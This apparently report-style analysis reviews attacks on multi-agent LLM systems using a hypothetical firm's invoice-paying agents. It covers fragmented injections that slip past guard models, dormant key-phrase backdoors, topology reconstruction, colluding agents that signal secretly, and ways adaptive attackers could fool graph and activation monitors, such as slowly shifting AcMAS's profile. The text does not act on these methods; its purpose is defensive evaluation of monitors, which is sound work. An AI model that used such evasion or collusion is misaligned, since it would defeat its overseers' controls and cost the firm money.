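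The filters were PromptGuard and four versions of Llama Guard, small models trained to flag malicious or harmful text. Khan and colleagues scored them by F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of flagged texts that are malicious and *R* is the share of malicious texts that get flagged. Even the best filter, Llama-Guard-3-8B, scored nearly 30% lower on the tuned pieces than on ordinary harmful requests cut up the same way. In a separate test, PromptGuard often missed short fragments but caught longer ones, which suggests that cutting helps the attacker too. The attacker planned around the filters, so this was at least partly an adaptive test.

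With a filter on every link and Llama-2-7B as the target, the attack succeeded in about 78% of cases in a fully connected network and 60% in a chain. These rates probably overstate the danger to many systems, because Khan and colleagues assume that agents forward messages word for word. Agents that summarise would disrupt the tuned pieces, as SoS-VO found.

### Finding the smallest cut

The firm can use the same mathematics to decide where to put its checks. Anything that travels from the reader to the payer must cross any set of links that separates the two. The smallest such set is the minimum cut. If the links have different capacities, the minimum cut is the set with the lowest total capacity, which equals the maximum flow by a standard theorem of graph theory.

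The firm's six-agent system has nine links. The reader exchanges messages with the analyst, the checker, the records agent and the coordinator. The analyst, the checker and the records agent each exchange messages with the coordinator. The payer takes instructions from the coordinator and looks up account numbers with the records agent. Separating the reader from the payer takes two cuts if the payer's links are cut, and four if the reader's are. One cut can't be enough, because the routes reader–coordinator–payer and reader–records agent–payer share no link.

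| Layout of six agents | Links | Smallest cut | Links on shortest route | Possible routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, reader and payer at the ends | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Star, coordinator in the middle | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The firm's layout | 9 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Fully connected | 15 | 5 | 1 | 65 |

If every link carries at most 200 tokens per exchange, the attacker can get 200 tokens through at once in the chain or the star, 400 in the firm's layout and 1,000 in the fully connected one. This fits Khan and colleagues' finding that the fully connected network was the easiest to attack.

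Liang and colleagues' mesh resisted best, but this doesn't contradict that finding, because the mesh was not fully connected. The agent where the attack entered was linked to only one other agent, so the smallest cut was a single link despite the many routes beyond it. But the smallest cut doesn't explain every result. Stars did worse than chains against TOMA even though both have a smallest cut of one, probably because the planted text had to get past fewer agents in a star.

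In this example, the specialists' votes control the route through the coordinator, but the firm could easily overlook that a false account number can go from the reader to the records agent and on to the payer without any vote. If the coordinator supplied the account number instead, the firm could remove the link between the records agent and the payer. The payer would then have only one link to the rest of the network, and the firm could put its strictest check there.

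The calculation has to include every channel. If all six agents in a chain could also read and write a shared file, the reader could reach the payer in two steps, and the smallest cut would rise from one to two. Token limits are also a poor defence against false data, because a false account number takes up only a few tokens.

### A defence that uses the map

T-Guard, the defence that Liang and colleagues propose against TOMA, first checks the exposed agents by comparing what each one reports about a page with a separate summary of the page's visible text. If the two disagree, T-Guard uses the contamination model to estimate which other agents the problem may have reached, then restricts or quarantines agents according to their taint. It therefore has to detect a problem before it can act, like the graph-based monitors that look for suspicious patterns in the messages between agents.

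In 1,000 runs on one framework with GPT-4o, T-Guard reduced the average attack success rate from about 48% to 5.2%. With T-Guard, the rate ranged from 2.6% in the mesh to 8.2% in the ring. The check on exposed agents caught about 94% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of harmless content.

Liang and colleagues call the blocked attacks adaptive, but they describe none designed to defeat T-Guard. The check detects mismatches between a page and the agent's report of it, so it would miss a forged invoice that the reader copied accurately. In the prototype, each agent also looks up the current restrictions itself before it acts, but an attacker who controls the reader's software could skip that step.

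### Attacks that wait for the right route

The smallest cut offers less protection if the attacker has already planted something inside a privileged agent. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes a coordinator that splits a user's request into segments and sends each to a specialist. The attacker hides instructions in one specialist and writes a request with an innocent-looking key phrase in one segment. The attack activates only if that segment reaches the compromised specialist.

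Arif and colleagues simulated the coordinator's choices. They sent a segment about an account to the compromised specialist with probability *α*, or *α* + *ρ* (capped at 1) if the segment contained the key phrase. The attack counted as successful if the specialist's output contained an agreed marker, whether or not the agent did any damage. With GPT-5-mini, it succeeded in 22% of cases at *ρ* = 0, 51% at *ρ* = 0.4 and 73% at *ρ* = 0.8. These rates show how much routing matters, but the simulation didn't test whether a phrase could change a real coordinator's choices that much.

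The network's layout made little difference. Average success over three settings of *ρ* was 50% in stars, 52% in chains and 57% in branching networks without loops. Assigning tasks by a fixed rule, regardless of how a request is worded, would keep *ρ* at zero, but the risk would remain because some account requests would normally go to the compromised specialist anyway.

PromptGuard and four versions of Llama Guard, which inspected individual prompts or outputs, detected far fewer attacks once Arif and colleagues had optimised the placement of the key phrase and hidden instructions. The smaller filters detected almost none. Restricting each specialist to approved tools, and showing it only its own segment, reduced the attack's success rate but not to zero. Limiting what the compromised specialist sees can't hide the key phrase from it, because the phrase is in its own segment. Arif and colleagues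 did not tailor the attack to these defences, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

Testing a specialist before deployment may help more than the attack's design suggests. The hidden instructions were meant to stay dormant until the key phrase appeared, but with Mistral-7B in a chain, they activated without it in half the runs.

### Can the firm hide its layout?

If a planned route helps an attacker as much as TOMA's results suggest, the firm has good reason to keep its topology secret. In *Web Weaver*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could reconstruct the whole topology from one compromised agent anywhere in the network. Their attack, WebWeaver, first identifies which agent wrote each message that the compromised agent receives. It did this with an F1 between 0.88 and 0.98. Although all the agents in a system ran on the same model, the attack could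 tell them apart because their different roles gave them recognisable writing styles.

The active version of WebWeaver then gets neighbouring agents to hand over their conversation histories. Its F1 score for identifying the network's links ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 across four sets of questions. In the hardest set, every link it reported was real, but it missed 23% of the links. A passive version sends no messages and uses a model to infer the rest of the network from the part the compromised agent can see. It scored between 0.79 and 0.82.

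Xiong and colleagues tested two defences. A filter that blocked requests for agents' identities almost completely stopped an earlier attack but did not stop WebWeaver, which makes no such requests. Llama Guard, running on the honest agents and given one example of the attack, limited the active version's score to between 0.56 and 0.69. The score rose to between 0.72 and 1.00 after the attacker tuned the request. The passive version makes no request that either defence could block.

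These results generously assume that the attacker knows which agents take part and has collected labelled conversations in a separate system of their own. That is plausible in Xiong and colleagues' example, where universities run agents on joint projects and see one another's agents at work. An attacker who broke into the firm's reader would first have to guess the other agents' roles and build a convincing replica. Keeping the roles and system prompts secret may therefore protect the network's shape better than hiding the links themselves.

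An attacker may not need to control any agent to learn the network's shape. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) considers outsiders who try to reconstruct it only by sending queries and reading the responses. CIA, another attack from 2026, infers which agents are linked from how closely their outputs are related in meaning. In *Illusion* (2026), Cheung, Guo and colleagues gave CIA the messages between agents and its most favourable settings, and it found the links with an F1 above 0.87.

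Cheung and colleagues' defence, Illusion, adds fake links that carry fake messages. It lowered CIA's score to 0.62. The score of GPT-5.4, which inferred the map directly from the messages, fell from above 0.62 to below 0.38. The system's answers stayed largely the same. They also report that the fake links still worked against an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to discard suspicious messages first. Another defence, MIRAGE, presents a false map by rewriting or suppressing messages, but they point out that it fails if the attacker can see the real messages. A compromised agent sees at least the messages addressed to it.

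Each fake link delivers a real message to an agent, so it is also a new route for an attack. For example, a fake link from the analyst to the payer would raise the firm's smallest cut from two links to three. Illusion rejects fake links that change the system's answers too much in normal use, but that test can't show what a link would carry if the sender had been compromised or misled.

On this evidence, secrecy delays attackers but doesn't stop them. An attacker needs only one usable route to the payer, and even a badly damaged map may contain one. Attackers can also try again. If the 6% success rate for TOMA's random routes applied to each invoice independently, 20 invoices would give an attacker a 71% chance of at least one success. With planned routes and a 54% success rate, two invoices would give a 79% chance. The delay helps only if the firm notices the failed attempts and responds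 before another succeeds.

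## Can monitoring the messages between agents catch the attack?

The firm has to monitor its agents' messages to one another to notice failed attempts. It could run a guard model such as Llama Guard on each message separately, label every message with its origin, or compare the agents' messages and look for an agent that stands out.

Guard models are the easiest to add because they need only the message. But they detect text that is harmful in itself, so they did badly when Khan and colleagues cut an attack into pieces. The attack on the firm is even harder to catch because "Pay 4,200 euros to account 7731" is an ordinary sentence, and neither a guard model nor a perplexity filter can detect that the number is false without something to compare it with. Yang and colleagues describe a similar limit for collusion. Two compromised agents can coordinate through messages that are each harmless,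 so checking content alone can't establish that their votes are independent.

Origin labels mark a message as coming from another agent, so that the receiving model is less likely to treat an instruction in it as the user's. Researchers proposed them alongside Prompt Infection, an attack in which a malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent. Labels do little about false data, because a wrong account number is not an instruction. Yang and colleagues also point out that summaries and handovers may drop the information about origin that a later decision needs. If the coordinator passes the account number to the payer, a simple label would name only the coordinator, but a label that kept the whole history would show that the number came only from the reader.

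### Looking for the odd one out

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, describes research on the risks of interaction between agents as still largely exploratory. Several monitors designed for groups of agents treat the conversation as a graph, with agents as points and messages as links.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, developed an early one. After each round of discussion, G-Safeguard turns every agent's messages into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. It does this with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. It also calculates a vector for each link from the messages sent along it. A graph neural network then updates each agent's vector using the vectors of the agents that send it messages:

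*h*ᵢ(new) = COMB(*h*ᵢ, AGGR{ψ(*h*ⱼ, *e*ᵢⱼ)}).

Here *h*ᵢ is the vector of agent *i*, *h*ⱼ is the vector of an agent *j* that sends it messages, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the vector of the link between them. The function ψ merges a sender's vector with the link's, AGGR pools the results from all senders, and COMB combines the pooled result with the agent's own vector. Repeating the update adds information from agents further away. A classifier then turns each vector into a probability that the agent is compromised, and G-Safeguard cuts flagged agents' outgoing links before the next round.

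Wang and colleagues needed conversations with known attackers to train the classifier. Few firms have such records, and a detector trained on one kind of attack may miss another. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a detector on normal conversations only. It joins three vectors for each agent: the agent's own, a combination of its neighbours' and the average of the whole group. A small network then condenses them into one vector, *z*ᵢ.

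Since the training data contains no attacks, Miao and colleagues imitate them by adding noise to some agents' message vectors. A vector *x* becomes *x* + *α*‖*x*‖*u*, where ‖*x*‖ is its length, *u* is a random direction of length 1 and *α* sets the strength of the noise. The network learns to place normal agents close together and corrupted ones far away. When the detector is in use, each agent gets an anomaly score

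*s*ᵢ = −(1/*N*) Σⱼ sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ),

where *N* is the number of agents and sim is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The agents with the highest scores lose their links.

Suppose the reader, the analyst, the checker and the coordinator discuss an invoice. The last three agree, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.2 to the reader. The reader scores −0.40 and the others −0.75 each, so BlindGuard flags the reader. But if the reader has already persuaded the analyst and the checker, and only the coordinator objects, the same calculation flags the coordinator. This could easily happen in the firm's original arrangement, where the analyst and the checker see only the reader's extract.

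Even without persuasion, two messages that differ only in an account number will usually have almost the same vector. BlindGuard is trained on larger deviations than that. It worked best with *α* between 0.3 and 0.8, and hardly did better than guessing when Miao and colleagues trained it with *α* = 0.03.

### How much the graph detectors catch

Miao and colleagues compared the two detectors on groups of GPT-4o-mini agents, and the attacker controlled three agents in every group. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen compromised agent gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 50%. Across six tests in each of four layouts, G-Safeguard scored between 94% and 100% when it had been trained on the attack, and BlindGuard scored between 60% and 94%. The table gives the AUC for one of these tests, in which false entries in the compromised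 agents' memory led them to spread wrong answers. It also gives G-Safeguard's result when it had been trained only on a different attack, malicious instructions in a prompt.

| Layout | G-Safeguard, trained on this attack | G-Safeguard, trained on another attack | BlindGuard, trained on no attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 94.7% | 59.6% | 73.3% |
| Tree | 93.8% | 60.4% | 78.7% |
| Star | 96.4% | 64.0% | 75.6% |
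| Random | 95.6% | 60.4% | 78.2% |

G-Safeguard is clearly better against a familiar attack but worse against an unfamiliar one. A firm can't know which attack it will face, so the results for the unfamiliar attack are probably the fairer guide to how well G-Safeguard would protect it.

Wang and colleagues tested their own detector, G-Safeguard, on groups of agents running on five models. Its accuracy in identifying attackers was mostly above 75%, and above 80% in CAMEL, a framework in which agents play different roles. In a star-shaped network of DeepSeek-V3 agents, the share giving wrong or malicious answers rose from 25% to 74% over three rounds of discussion without G-Safeguard, but only to 29% with it. The detector was trained on groups of eight agents but also worked in much larger ones, reducing the share from 51% to 12% in a group of 65.

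G-Safeguard's protection did not carry over to every model, however. Wang and colleagues trained it on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents. Against attacks that work through a tool's output, it cut the share of misled GPT-4o-mini agents from 40% to 4% when the agents were arranged in a star. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share was higher with it than without it in all four layouts, rising from 17% to 25% in the star. A firm that mixes models to resist attacks would have to test its detector on that mixture.

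BlindGuard's results also depend on knowing the number of attackers. In the main tests, it flagged exactly three agents, and there were always three attackers. In a group with no attacker, the same rule would cut off three honest agents, and in the firm's original system it would leave only one agent connected. Miao and colleagues therefore also tried flagging agents whose score passed a fixed threshold. The attack success rate stayed within five percentage points of the earlier figure in six of eight tests and rose from about 9% to about 15% in the other two.

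A good detector can't fully make up for agents that are easy to mislead. When Miao and colleagues ran the groups on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, BlindGuard's AUC stayed similar but the attacks did more harm. With agents linked at random, malicious prompts succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence, 46% with BlindGuard and 21% with G-Safeguard. BlindGuard added little delay, with three rounds of discussion taking about 34 seconds instead of 32.

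### Checking a message before delivery

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard analyze a round after it has ended. By then the payer may have sent the money, and cutting the reader's links won't bring it back. Cutting links also stops any useful work the agent was doing. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid both problems by estimating a message's effect before delivering it.

SAIGuard represents each agent as a vector that covers its role, memory, tools and past messages. It adds the new message's vector to the recipient's, then runs a graph neural network in which each layer represents one round of communication. The network produces a rough forecast of every agent's state two rounds later, and a combined state for the whole group, without running the agents.

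A second network, trained only on normal conversations, then tries to reconstruct the forecast. It should reconstruct familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the message would push the group somewhere unusual. SAIGuard sets its threshold from the errors in normal conversations:

*τ* = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD,

where MAD is the median distance of the errors from their own median. For errors that follow a bell curve, this puts the threshold three standard deviations above the middle. If any agent's error or the group's error passes its threshold, SAIGuard blocks a message from outside. For a message between agents, it discards the text and asks the sender to write it again.

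Shi and colleagues motivate the forecast with a test on six agents, in which a tool attack changed each agent's state by at most 3% but the combined state by 52%. They interpret this as harm building up through communication, which may be too strong a reading. If the combined state is an average, a gap this large can arise only when the agents' vectors almost cancel out, and then even a small change is a large percentage. Although the forecast is central to SAIGuard's design, removing it lowered the F1 for spotting malicious messages only from 98.7% to 95.9%.

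The main experiments used eight GPT-4o-mini agents and three attack instances. The table gives averages over four layouts. A group's answer counts as accurate if at least half of its agents are right. XG-Guard, another graph detector, examines individual words as well as whole messages.

| Defence | Task accuracy | Attack success, all attacks | Malicious prompts | Tool attacks | Poisoned memory | Altered messages |
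|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 34.6% | 19.3% | 54.1% | 51.2% | 14.0% |
| BlindGuard | 76.1% | 20.3% | 12.5% | 28.1% | 39.8% | 0.8% |
| G-Safeguard | 79.5% | 17.4% | 9.4% | 18.1% | 39.7% | 2.3% |
| XG-Guard | 80.1% | 16.5% | 9.1% | 17.5% | 39.0% | 0.5% |
| SAIGuard | 89.8% | 5.4% | 8.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

SAIGuard did much better than the other defences against tool attacks and poisoned memory, and about the same against malicious prompts. But the comparison favours SAIGuard, because when it detected an attack on an agent, the experiment replaced the malicious prompt with a harmless one, which in effect made the agent honest again. The other defences could only cut the agent off. Replacing the prompt is realistic if the attacker got in through a document that the firm can discard. An attacker who controls the reader's weights or server, however, would answer every request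 to rewrite a message with another false one. Shi and colleagues designed the rewriting for honest senders whose messages somebody altered in transit.

The table may also understate how well the older detectors work. Shi and colleagues and Miao and colleagues both tested G-Safeguard on GPT-4o-mini with poisoned memory from the same source. It reduced the attack success rate from 51% to 40% in the table, but from 23% to 4% on average in Miao and colleagues' tests. The two teams evidently set up or scored the attack differently, so SAIGuard's lead might be much smaller under other conditions.

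Shi and colleagues give no figures for SAIGuard's delay or token use. SAIGuard runs every message through an embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters and a two-layer network before delivering it, which probably takes little time and compute compared with running the agents. Each rewritten message requires another call to the sender's model, so most of the overhead would depend on how often SAIGuard raises an alarm.

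### Why most alarms would be false

Attacks are common in these experiments but should be rare in a working system, so a larger share of alarms there would be false. Suppose the firm's agents exchange 10,000 messages in a month and 10 of them are malicious. A monitor that catches 95% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would look excellent in a research paper. At the firm, it would catch 9.5 of the 10 malicious messages on average, but it would also flag about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 1 in 22 of the roughly 209 alarms would be real.

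SAIGuard's alerts would also be much less reliable if malicious messages were rare. On one benchmark, 98.4% of the messages it flagged were malicious, and it caught 99.0% of the malicious ones. If three in eight messages were malicious, in line with the three attacks among eight agents, it must have wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. At the firm's rate of 10 malicious messages in 10,000, it would raise about 99 false alarms for every 10 correct ones, and only 9% of the messages it flagged would be malicious.

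The threshold formula leads to a similar estimate. A value from a bell curve is more than three standard deviations above the mean only 0.13% of the time. But for a group of eight agents, SAIGuard checks nine values, one for each agent and one for the whole group, and any of them can trigger an alarm. If the nine were independent, about 1.2% of harmless messages would trigger a false alarm.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after each one. Asking an agent to rewrite 100 harmless messages a month takes little effort, but cutting off an honest analyst 200 times would make the system hard to use. An employee who needed two minutes to review each of the 209 alarms would spend seven hours a month on them and might soon stop reading carefully. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about 1 in 1,000 harmless messages.

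A second check on the flagged messages would help a lot if it made different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates, it would leave 13 alarms, 9 of them real. But two monitors that rely on similar embeddings tend to misjudge the same messages, so the firm would do better to follow the monitor with a different kind of check, such as a call to the supplier.

### Attackers who know the monitor

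Of the three graph-based monitors, only BlindGuard was tested against an attack adapted to it. Miao and colleagues had the compromised agents make their wrong answers resemble honest reasoning. BlindGuard's AUC was between 76% and 84%, about the same as against the ordinary attack and slightly higher in two of the four layouts. This suggests the adapted attack was too simple to be much of a test. It used a fixed instruction and didn't search for messages that BlindGuard would miss.

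Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard and G-Safeguard against colluding agents, one of which behaved conspicuously to draw detection away from the others. When agents were linked at random, the attack succeeded in 31% of cases without a defence, 20% with G-Safeguard and 18% with BlindGuard. Shi and colleagues tested SAIGuard only against attacks that were not adapted to it.

Xiong, Nasr, Zhang and their colleagues tested other kinds of monitor, which did badly against prepared attackers. One of the defences that failed, Spotlighting, marks text by whether it is trusted. Origin labels would work in much the same way, so labels alone probably wouldn't stop a determined attacker either. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that message tampering is harder to detect when it is designed to stay close to the original wording.

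White-box access to the reader makes this preparation easier but not trivial. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard both use public embedding models and have public code, so an attacker could build a similar detector and test messages against it. But BlindGuard scores an agent by comparing it with the whole group, so the attacker would have to guess what the analyst, the checker and the coordinator will write. A message that blends in with the wrong guess may stand out in the real conversation. Nobody has measured how much protection this gives.

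The monitor can also become a target. Yang and colleagues note that a monitor's guarantees depend on the coverage and integrity of the records it receives. SAIGuard, for example, needs each agent's memory and history, and an attacker who runs the reader's server could supply false records. A monitor that covers the whole system can follow an attack across several agents, but it also concentrates sensitive information and control in one place.

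The firm may be able to check account numbers without judging wording, by using a simple program to compare the number in every payment instruction with one the supplier has confirmed. Rephrasing the message would not change the result. The confirmed numbers would have to be stored where the reader can't edit them, which rules out the shared supplier file.

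## Can reading an agent's activations reveal what its messages hide?

The message "Pay 4,200 euros to account 7731" looks the same whether the agent copied the payment details from a genuine invoice or obeyed an instruction hidden in a tampered one. The activations behind it probably differ, because they depend on everything the model has read, including any hidden instruction. A monitor might therefore find traces of an attack in the activations when the message contains none.

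The firm needs genuine activations to monitor an agent this way, so it has to run the model on hardware it trusts. It could do that only for the reader agent, whose weights are public and so can also be studied by an attacker. The other three agents' interfaces return only text.

### Steering an agent back to normal

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, introduced AcMAS, which compares each agent's activations with a profile of normal ones. It uses the vector *h* that the model's last layer computes at the last token of a response, because by then the model has processed the whole input. To build the profile, the firm records these vectors during *M* ordinary responses, scales each to length 1 and averages them:

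*μ* = (1/*M*) Σ *h*ⱼ/‖*h*ⱼ‖.

About 50 recordings were enough in the tests. The divergence of agent *i* from the profile is

*δ*ᵢ = 1 − sim(*h*ᵢ, *μ*),

where sim is the same similarity that BlindGuard uses, so an agent that matches the profile exactly has a divergence of 0. AcMAS flags any agent above 0.12. Xu and colleagues chose this threshold with labelled examples of normal and compromised agents, so the profile needs no examples of attacks but the threshold does.

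AcMAS then has the flagged agent write its response again, with a corrected activation:

*h*ᵢ(new) = *h*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ(*μ* − *h*ᵢ), where *λ*ᵢ = (*δ*ᵢ − 0.12)/(0.35 − 0.12), kept between 0 and 1.

Only about 5% of the compromised agents in the calibration data diverged by more than 0.35. If the reader's divergence is 0.235, *λ* is 0.115/0.23 = 0.5, and the activation moves halfway to the profile. For example, an activation value of 0.8 becomes 0.5 if the profile's value is 0.2. At a divergence of 0.13, *λ* is only about 0.04, so AcMAS barely corrects an agent just over the threshold. At 0.35 or more, *λ* is 1 and the profile replaces the activation entirely. Because the profile is the same for every invoice, a strong correction also removes information about the current invoice.

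### Detection and recovery

Xu and colleagues ran the main tests on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with up to 40% of the agents compromised. In two of the five attack scenarios, attackers inserted misleading text, worded like ordinary content, into the prompts for common-sense and mathematics questions. In another, they manipulated tool outputs, and in the remaining two they planted false entries in agents' memories. Each scenario ran both synchronously, with agents responding in rounds, and asynchronously, with each agent starting when its task was ready.

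The table gives averages over the five scenarios. A completed task is one where the system produced a final answer, right or wrong.

| Defence | F1, synchronous | F1, asynchronous | Honest agents flagged, synchronous | Honest agents flagged, asynchronous | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 88% | – |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 | 33% | 55% | 22% | 78% |
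| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.43 | 23% | 48% | 13% | 83% |
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 | 5% | 6% | 3% | 98% |

The two graph monitors did much worse in asynchronous systems because they are designed for messages that arrive in rounds. AcMAS scores each response separately, so timing hardly affects it. Its lead in synchronous systems may be partly due to well-chosen thresholds. G-Safeguard's AUC there averaged 92%, so a better threshold might have narrowed the gap.

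Steering also restored correct answers. On the common-sense questions, accuracy was 98.9% without an attack, 16.1% under attack with no defense, 78.9% with G-Safeguard and 98.6% with AcMAS. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of research, the share of exactly correct answers was 62.1% without an attack, 4.4% under attack with no defense, 35.5% with G-Safeguard and 61.9% with AcMAS.

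To separate the benefit of steering from that of better detection, Xu and colleagues had AcMAS isolate flagged agents on HotPotQA instead of correcting them. Task completion fell from 98% to 68%, and attack success rose from 5% to 15%. These figures exactly match G-Safeguard's on the same questions, which is surprising because AcMAS finds more attackers and flags fewer honest agents. It is still plausible that isolation does worse than correction, because each HotPotQA agent does a step that the next one needs.

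*INFA-Guard*, a graph monitor from 2026, offers an alternative to both removing and steering an agent. It replaces suspected attackers with honest agents and uses a language model to clean up the replies of agents the attackers have misled.

It is less clear that steering would help an agent that reads a tampered invoice. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an agent's poisoned memory gives England as J. R. R. Tolkien's birthplace. After steering, the agent gives the right answer, Bloemfontein. The model may well have learned that fact in training, but it never learned the supplier's account number. Steering could help the agent ignore a hidden instruction if the right number is also on the invoice, but it can't recover a number that appears nowhere in the input.

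Like SAIGuard, AcMAS would raise mostly false alarms at the firm, about 480 for every 9 correct ones if 10 in 10,000 responses were malicious. But each false alarm would add less than a fifth of a second of computation, and most would probably trigger only a weak correction, because honest agents are unlikely to score far above the threshold.

### An attack or an unfamiliar task?

A new task can make an agent's activations look unusual even when there is no attack. When Xu and colleagues built the profile on common-sense questions and then gave the agents tasks with tools, AcMAS flagged every honest agent. It still did so after they added 100 recordings from the new task to the original 100. With 200 added, it flagged 16% of honest agents, and with 300, 7%. Discarding the old profile and building a new one takes only 50 to 100 new recordings. But the firm would have to know that the work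 had changed, and that nobody was attacking while it recorded.

The tests may also have made detection too easy. In Xu and colleagues' memory-poisoning example, the attacking agent's system prompt differs from the honest agents' prompt and tells it to convince the others of its answer. The last activation reflects the whole input, so AcMAS may partly have detected the different prompt. A test in which honest and compromised agents share a prompt and differ only in one memory entry would settle this.

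AcMAS also needs a separate profile for each model. With these profiles, it reached more than 97% accuracy on each of four open models. All the agents in each group ran on the same model, and Xu and colleagues left groups that mix models to future work.

### Reading the attention of a trusted model

The firm can also read the activations of a model that receives the message, rather than the sender's. In *To trust or not to trust* (first circulated as *Attention Knows Whom to Trust*), He, Dai and colleagues (2025) give every message to a separate trusted model, Llama-3.1-8B. Their method, A-Trust, measures that model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences its next step.

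The model computes attention in 32 layers, each with 32 parallel units called heads. For each head and layer, A-Trust takes the geometric mean of the attention on the message's *n* tokens, (*α*₁ × … × *α*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and then averages over the layers to get 32 numbers per message. Six simple classifiers turn these numbers into the probabilities that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written, and the system blocks the message if any probability is too high.

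A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages across four attacks, four sets of questions and three layouts. Perplexity scores and ratings by a prompted language model caught 43% to 68% of them. When there was no attack and the group answered correctly, A-Trust flagged 7% to 10% of messages. It did about as well when the agents ran on GPT-4o, whose activations are not public, so the firm could use it on all four of its agents.

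Blocking messages helped more against some attacks than others. In a fully connected group answering physics questions, an attack that makes the system refuse its task succeeded in 95% of cases without A-Trust and 24% with it. An attack that rewrites one agent's role to introduce subtle errors raised the group's error rate from 40% to 68%, and A-Trust lowered it to 48%.

The method is weakest at detecting false statements, and factual accuracy matters most for invoices. At its best threshold, the classifier for false statements wrongly flagged 33% of the messages that contained none. He et al. therefore send uncertain cases to a Gemini model with access to Google Search, but a search is unlikely to show which bank account a supplier uses.

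He et al. also keep a record for each agent and remove any agent with violations in more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries. In their tests, this removed every attacker and no honest agents. But those attackers misbehaved persistently, and a reader that falsified one invoice in ten would stay far below the 80% limit.

He et al. discuss, but don't test, attackers who know about A-Trust. They consider it unrealistic for an attacker to tune messages against the trust scores, because outsiders can't query the system. That seems too optimistic. The trusted model, training data and code are public, so an attacker could build a close copy, as they could with G-Safeguard and BlindGuard.

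### Combining evidence from several agents

Collusion is harder to find than a single compromised agent, because each colluder's activations may look only slightly unusual. HELIOS, a framework by Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, applies a probe to each agent, which is a small classifier trained to recognise collusion from activations, and combines the scores. One of its rules is a likelihood ratio:

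Λ = max over groups *G* of *p*_G(*X*)/*p*₀(*X*).

Here *X* stands for all the agents' scores, *p*₀(*X*) is how probable they are if nobody colludes, and *p*_G(*X*) is how probable they are if group *G* does. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more. HELIOS can average the ratio over the groups instead of taking the largest. Rose and colleagues know of no rule that is best for every group size and signal strength, and none was best in all their tests.

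Combining evidence from successive invoices would also help with the firm's false alarms. If the monitor multiplies the invoices' ratios and raises an alarm only when the product reaches 1/*α*, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most *α*. For *α* = 1%, the product must reach 100. If each invoice's scores were three times as probable under collusion as under innocence, the alarm would come at the fifth invoice, since 3⁵ is 243. The guarantee requires an accurate model of how scores vary in normal work, and it fails if the monitor takes the largest ratio over many possible groups.

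Rose and colleagues trained the probes on committee discussions and then tested them on blackjack games in which agents secretly signalled the card count. On each of four open models, the best rule reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. Without examples, language models that read only the transcripts couldn't tell games with collusion from games without it. Claude Sonnet, given examples from the committee discussions, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. The firm wouldn't know in advance which rule was best, so it would probably get a somewhat lower AUC.

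The agents in those games had been told to collude, and the probes transferred only partly to settings where agents colluded without being told to. In one such setting, the agents mentioned their coordination in 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a reliable activation monitor would be especially useful there. HELIOS also needs activations from every agent it compares. To use it, the firm would have to move the analyst and the checker to open models on its own machines, which would give attackers copies of those models too.

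### Tuned inputs, changed prompts and changed weights

None of these three methods has been tested against inputs tuned with gradients. An attacker who can compute gradients through both a model and its activation monitor can search for harmful inputs that leave the activations looking normal. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested three conventional monitors, one of which reads activations. Searches adapted to the monitor evaded all three at least 79% of the time, even without gradients. The paper's defence more than halved that rate. It fine-tunes the model so that harmful responses push its activations in a random direction that the operator keeps secret. An attacker who doesn't know this direction can't build an exact copy of the monitor. However, the tests covered only single models. An attacker who had broken into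 the reader's server might also find the secret direction there.

AcMAS is also vulnerable to a patient attacker. In synchronous systems, it updates the profile after each round, giving 70% weight to the old profile and 30% to the average of the agents it didn't flag. An attacker who stays just under the threshold could gradually shift the profile towards malicious behaviour. Xu and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest updating the profile only with responses classified as benign. But the update rule already excludes flagged agents, and this attacker's responses would be classified as benign.

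An attacker who forges an invoice doesn't need to be this patient. If the invoice contains a false account number but no hidden instruction, the reader processes it as usual, and its activations should look normal. They should also look normal if an attacker replaces the reader's message after the model has written it.

A changed system prompt is probably the easiest change to detect, and the results for AcMAS and HELIOS come partly from agents with special instructions. But if the firm runs the reader itself, it can compare the prompt with a stored copy, which takes less compute and gives no false alarms. A checksum does the same for weights altered after delivery.

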